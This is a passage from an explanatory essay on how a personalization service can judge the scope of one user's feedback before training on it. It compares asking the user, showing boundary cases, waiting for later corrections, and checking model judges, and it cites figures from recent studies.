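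That is encouraging, although the reviewer also saw the model's reasoning, which may have made agreement more likely. The decision is also coarser than the one about Dana, because a model can correctly rule out applying her feedback to other customers and still fail to determine whether it covers her bills.

### Asking the user

Only Dana knows what she meant, so the service could ask her. People seem to want questions when a preference is in doubt. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) showed annotators 500 dialogues in five languages, with three annotators for each, and had them choose between replies that used different strategies. The user's preference was settled in some dialogues and had become uncertain in others, as when someone who prefers savoury food mentions exploring local bakeries.

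Annotators chose the reply that acted on the user's preference 90.4% of the time when that preference was settled, but only 8.5% of the time when it was uncertain. In the uncertain cases, they chose a reply that asked for information or checked the preference 55.4% of the time, and one that offered options without committing 26.6% of the time. The annotators were judging other people's conversations, so they didn't experience the interruption. The uncertainty was also about what the user liked, not how broadly a correction applied.

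Models rarely asked for clarification when they should have. When the preference was uncertain, only 36.9% of replies from eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, mainly used a suitable strategy. When the models had to choose from four candidate replies, two of which were suitable, they chose a suitable one 82.4% of the time. As in the experiments by Jang and colleagues, the models could often recognize the right behaviour without producing it.

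Prompting didn't reliably close this gap. Adding examples made the models more careful when a preference had changed, but less likely to act on a settled one. Training helped more. Dey and colleagues added a reward for matching the model's internal representation of a strategy to the strategies people had chosen, which raised the average share of suitable replies from 55.5% to 65.5%.

When the researchers told models which strategy to use, the models carried it out on 95% of turns. A training service could therefore make the question a fixed step before training, which is easier than relying on the model to realize that it should ask.

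Whether that step is worthwhile depends on how uncertain the scope is and how much harm a wrong guess would do. Let $p(r)$ be the probability that Dana meant reading $r$, and let $L(a,r)$ be the number of answers with the wrong length if the service trains for reading $a$ instead. If her reply would settle the matter, the question is worth asking when it bothers her less than this many wrong answers:

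$$\min_a\sum_r p(r)\,L(a,r)$$

Suppose Dana will send 100 more requests, 40 of them how-to questions spread evenly among the rest, and will ask for detail halfway through. "Every answer" and "how-to questions only" then differ on 60 requests, and each differs from "until she asks for detail" on 50. If the probabilities are 0.5 for "every answer", 0.3 for "how-to questions only" and 0.2 for "until she asks for detail", the best guess is "every answer", with an expected 28 wrong lengths. It would be worth asking Dana one question to avoid them. If the service is already 95% sure of "every answer" and splits the rest evenly between the other two, the expected number of wrong lengths falls to about 3.

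*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the same general idea to assistants that carry out tasks. Its prompts list several candidate sets of preferences with their probabilities and ask for the one question that would best reveal what the user wants.

The case for asking is stronger before training than during a chat. Asking takes a few seconds either way, but it affects every later request if done before training and may improve only one response if done in a chat. However, the person who wrote the feedback may not know the answer. Here a member of staff wrote it, and only Dana can say whether she wants short explanations of her bill.

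### Showing a few boundary cases

People may also find an abstract question about scope hard to answer. A service could instead show Dana a request with a short answer and ask whether she would want the answer that short. A concrete case may be easier to judge than a rule, and the service could use her decision directly as a training label.

Two cases may be enough to tell what she meant. The service could show her a short answer about her bill and a short answer to a request for detail. If she accepts both, she wants every answer short. If she rejects only the answer about her bill, she wants short answers only to how-to questions. If she rejects only the answer to the request for detail, she wants short answers until she asks for detail. If she rejects both, she wants short answers only to how-to questions and only until she asks for more, which is a reading the service hadn't listed.

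C3PO could include this step with little extra work, because GPT-4 already writes hundreds of near-scope prompts. A service would need to pick the two or three prompts on which plausible readings of the feedback differ most, since a question from an unrelated domain would reveal nothing about Dana's intentions. The method still depends on GPT-4 to generate the right cases. If GPT-4 never writes a prompt that asks for detail, Dana can't reject a short answer to that kind of request.

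### Waiting for more feedback

The system could also change little at first and infer from later corrections how widely the feedback applies. The user then doesn't have to answer hypothetical questions, and the evidence comes from real requests.

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for coding agents and other assistants that work across many tasks. The system extracts the requested behaviour and its scope, conditions and exceptions from a correction. It doesn't apply a rule until the rule's meaning and scope are clear. Later feedback can refine or replace a rule, but the system must base each update on the user's own words. It stores the rules as text outside the model's weights.

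Simulated users corrected the agents on one set of tasks, and the researchers then tested the agents on new tasks with no further corrections. On ClawArena, a set of multi-step agent tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna violated 34.7% of the users' preferences with TellOnce and 73.6% with the strongest competing memory system. The main results include no separate figure for rules that the agent applied too widely, so they are stronger evidence of better adherence than of better judgement about scope.

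Waiting works badly when the user can't see the error. If Dana gets a two-line answer about sales tax that omits a filing deadline, she won't know to complain, and the service may treat her silence as approval. Most of the omissions in Cahyono's tests were ones the user couldn't see.

Waiting and asking can also complement each other. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) compares agents that can only ask before acting, agents that learn only from corrections afterwards, and agents that do both. The questions are meant to fill in missing information, and the corrections to keep up with changing preferences. A service could ask Dana one question, keep her feedback as text while she corrects its mistakes, and train an adapter only once the corrections have stopped.

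### When a model writes the boundary and grades the result

A service that does none of this and lets a model decide alone needs a way to check whether the model understood the user correctly. In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4 wrote the boundary and also did most of the scoring. Two recent studies give reason to doubt that automatic grading would catch a misunderstanding.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether models could infer a user's criticism without seeing it. They took 1,000 pieces of critical feedback from real conversations and had two models revise the criticized answers with and without the feedback. According to an automatic judge, Gemini 3 Flash addressed the user's complaint in 70% of cases without the feedback and 89% with it. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 26% and 53%.

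The exact rates are uncertain because the judge's verdicts on real conversations agreed only weakly with a person's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers also planted known errors in 2,000 technical answers, and agreement there was much better (0.81). On these answers too, feedback raised the rate of successful repairs, from 86.3% to 95.6% for Gemini and from 42.7% to 77.9% for Qwen.

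They then looked at the real conversations in which only the revision made with feedback had dealt with the complaint. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback and preferred the successful one in 34% of Gemini's cases and 54% of Qwen's, with ties counted as failures. Gemini 3 Flash also chose the right revision less often for planted errors it couldn't fix without help (72.2%) than for those it could fix alone (87.7%).

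GPT-4 had an advantage over that judge because it had the feedback when it scored answers. But it had only the sentence, which leaves the scope of the feedback open.

*PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that could see much more. It has 403 invented conversation histories, averaging about 27 turns, each with one answer that uses the history properly and one that contains a deliberate error. A judge sees one answer at a time and decides whether it uses the user's information appropriately, too little or too much. In one type of error, "scope leakage", the answer applies a preference beyond a limit that the history makes clear.

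| Judge | Scope leakage recognized, all histories | Overuse recognized, 100 histories | Good answers wrongly flagged, 100 histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 70.5% | 70.0% | 26.0% |
| GLM-5 | 63.6% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50.0% | 52.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.5% | 32.5% | 1.0% |
| Two people, on average | – | 56.3% | 5.5% |

Kimi detected more overuse than the two people did, but it also rejected about five times as many good answers. The public version of the paper omits separate results for a fifth judge, Claude Opus 4.6. Highlighting the relevant parts of the history helped only slightly, so finding the information wasn't the main difficulty. The judges did worst when they had to decide how strongly a preference should count or whether it carried over to a related task, and interpreting Dana's feedback involves the same kind of decision.

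The human annotators recognized 94.4% of the answers that neglected a relevant preference, but only slightly more than half of those that overused one. Perhaps overuse is harder to notice, or the annotators thought some of it was reasonable. When they separately judged how much each piece of information should influence the answer, they agreed with the benchmark in 86.3% of cases. So even human outside graders would not always settle a dispute about scope.

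A pipeline that uses one model for both jobs can therefore misread the user's feedback and still score well. If GPT-4 takes Dana's feedback to cover every answer, it writes no near-scope prompts about her bills, so neither the training data nor the tests contain long answers about bills. If GPT-4 later scores a short answer about a bill, it will probably count the brevity as a success. A low spillover score would show that the trained model's behavior matches GPT-4's reading of the sentence, which may not be what Dana meant.

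Using a different model as the judge may catch careless mistakes, but that model has no extra information about what Dana meant. The service needs some labels from her. She could mark 20 requests by whether she wants a short answer, and the service could keep them out of training and measure how often GPT-4's boundary agrees with her labels. An agreement rate of 90% would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is imprecise but enough to detect an interpretation that gets half her requests wrong.
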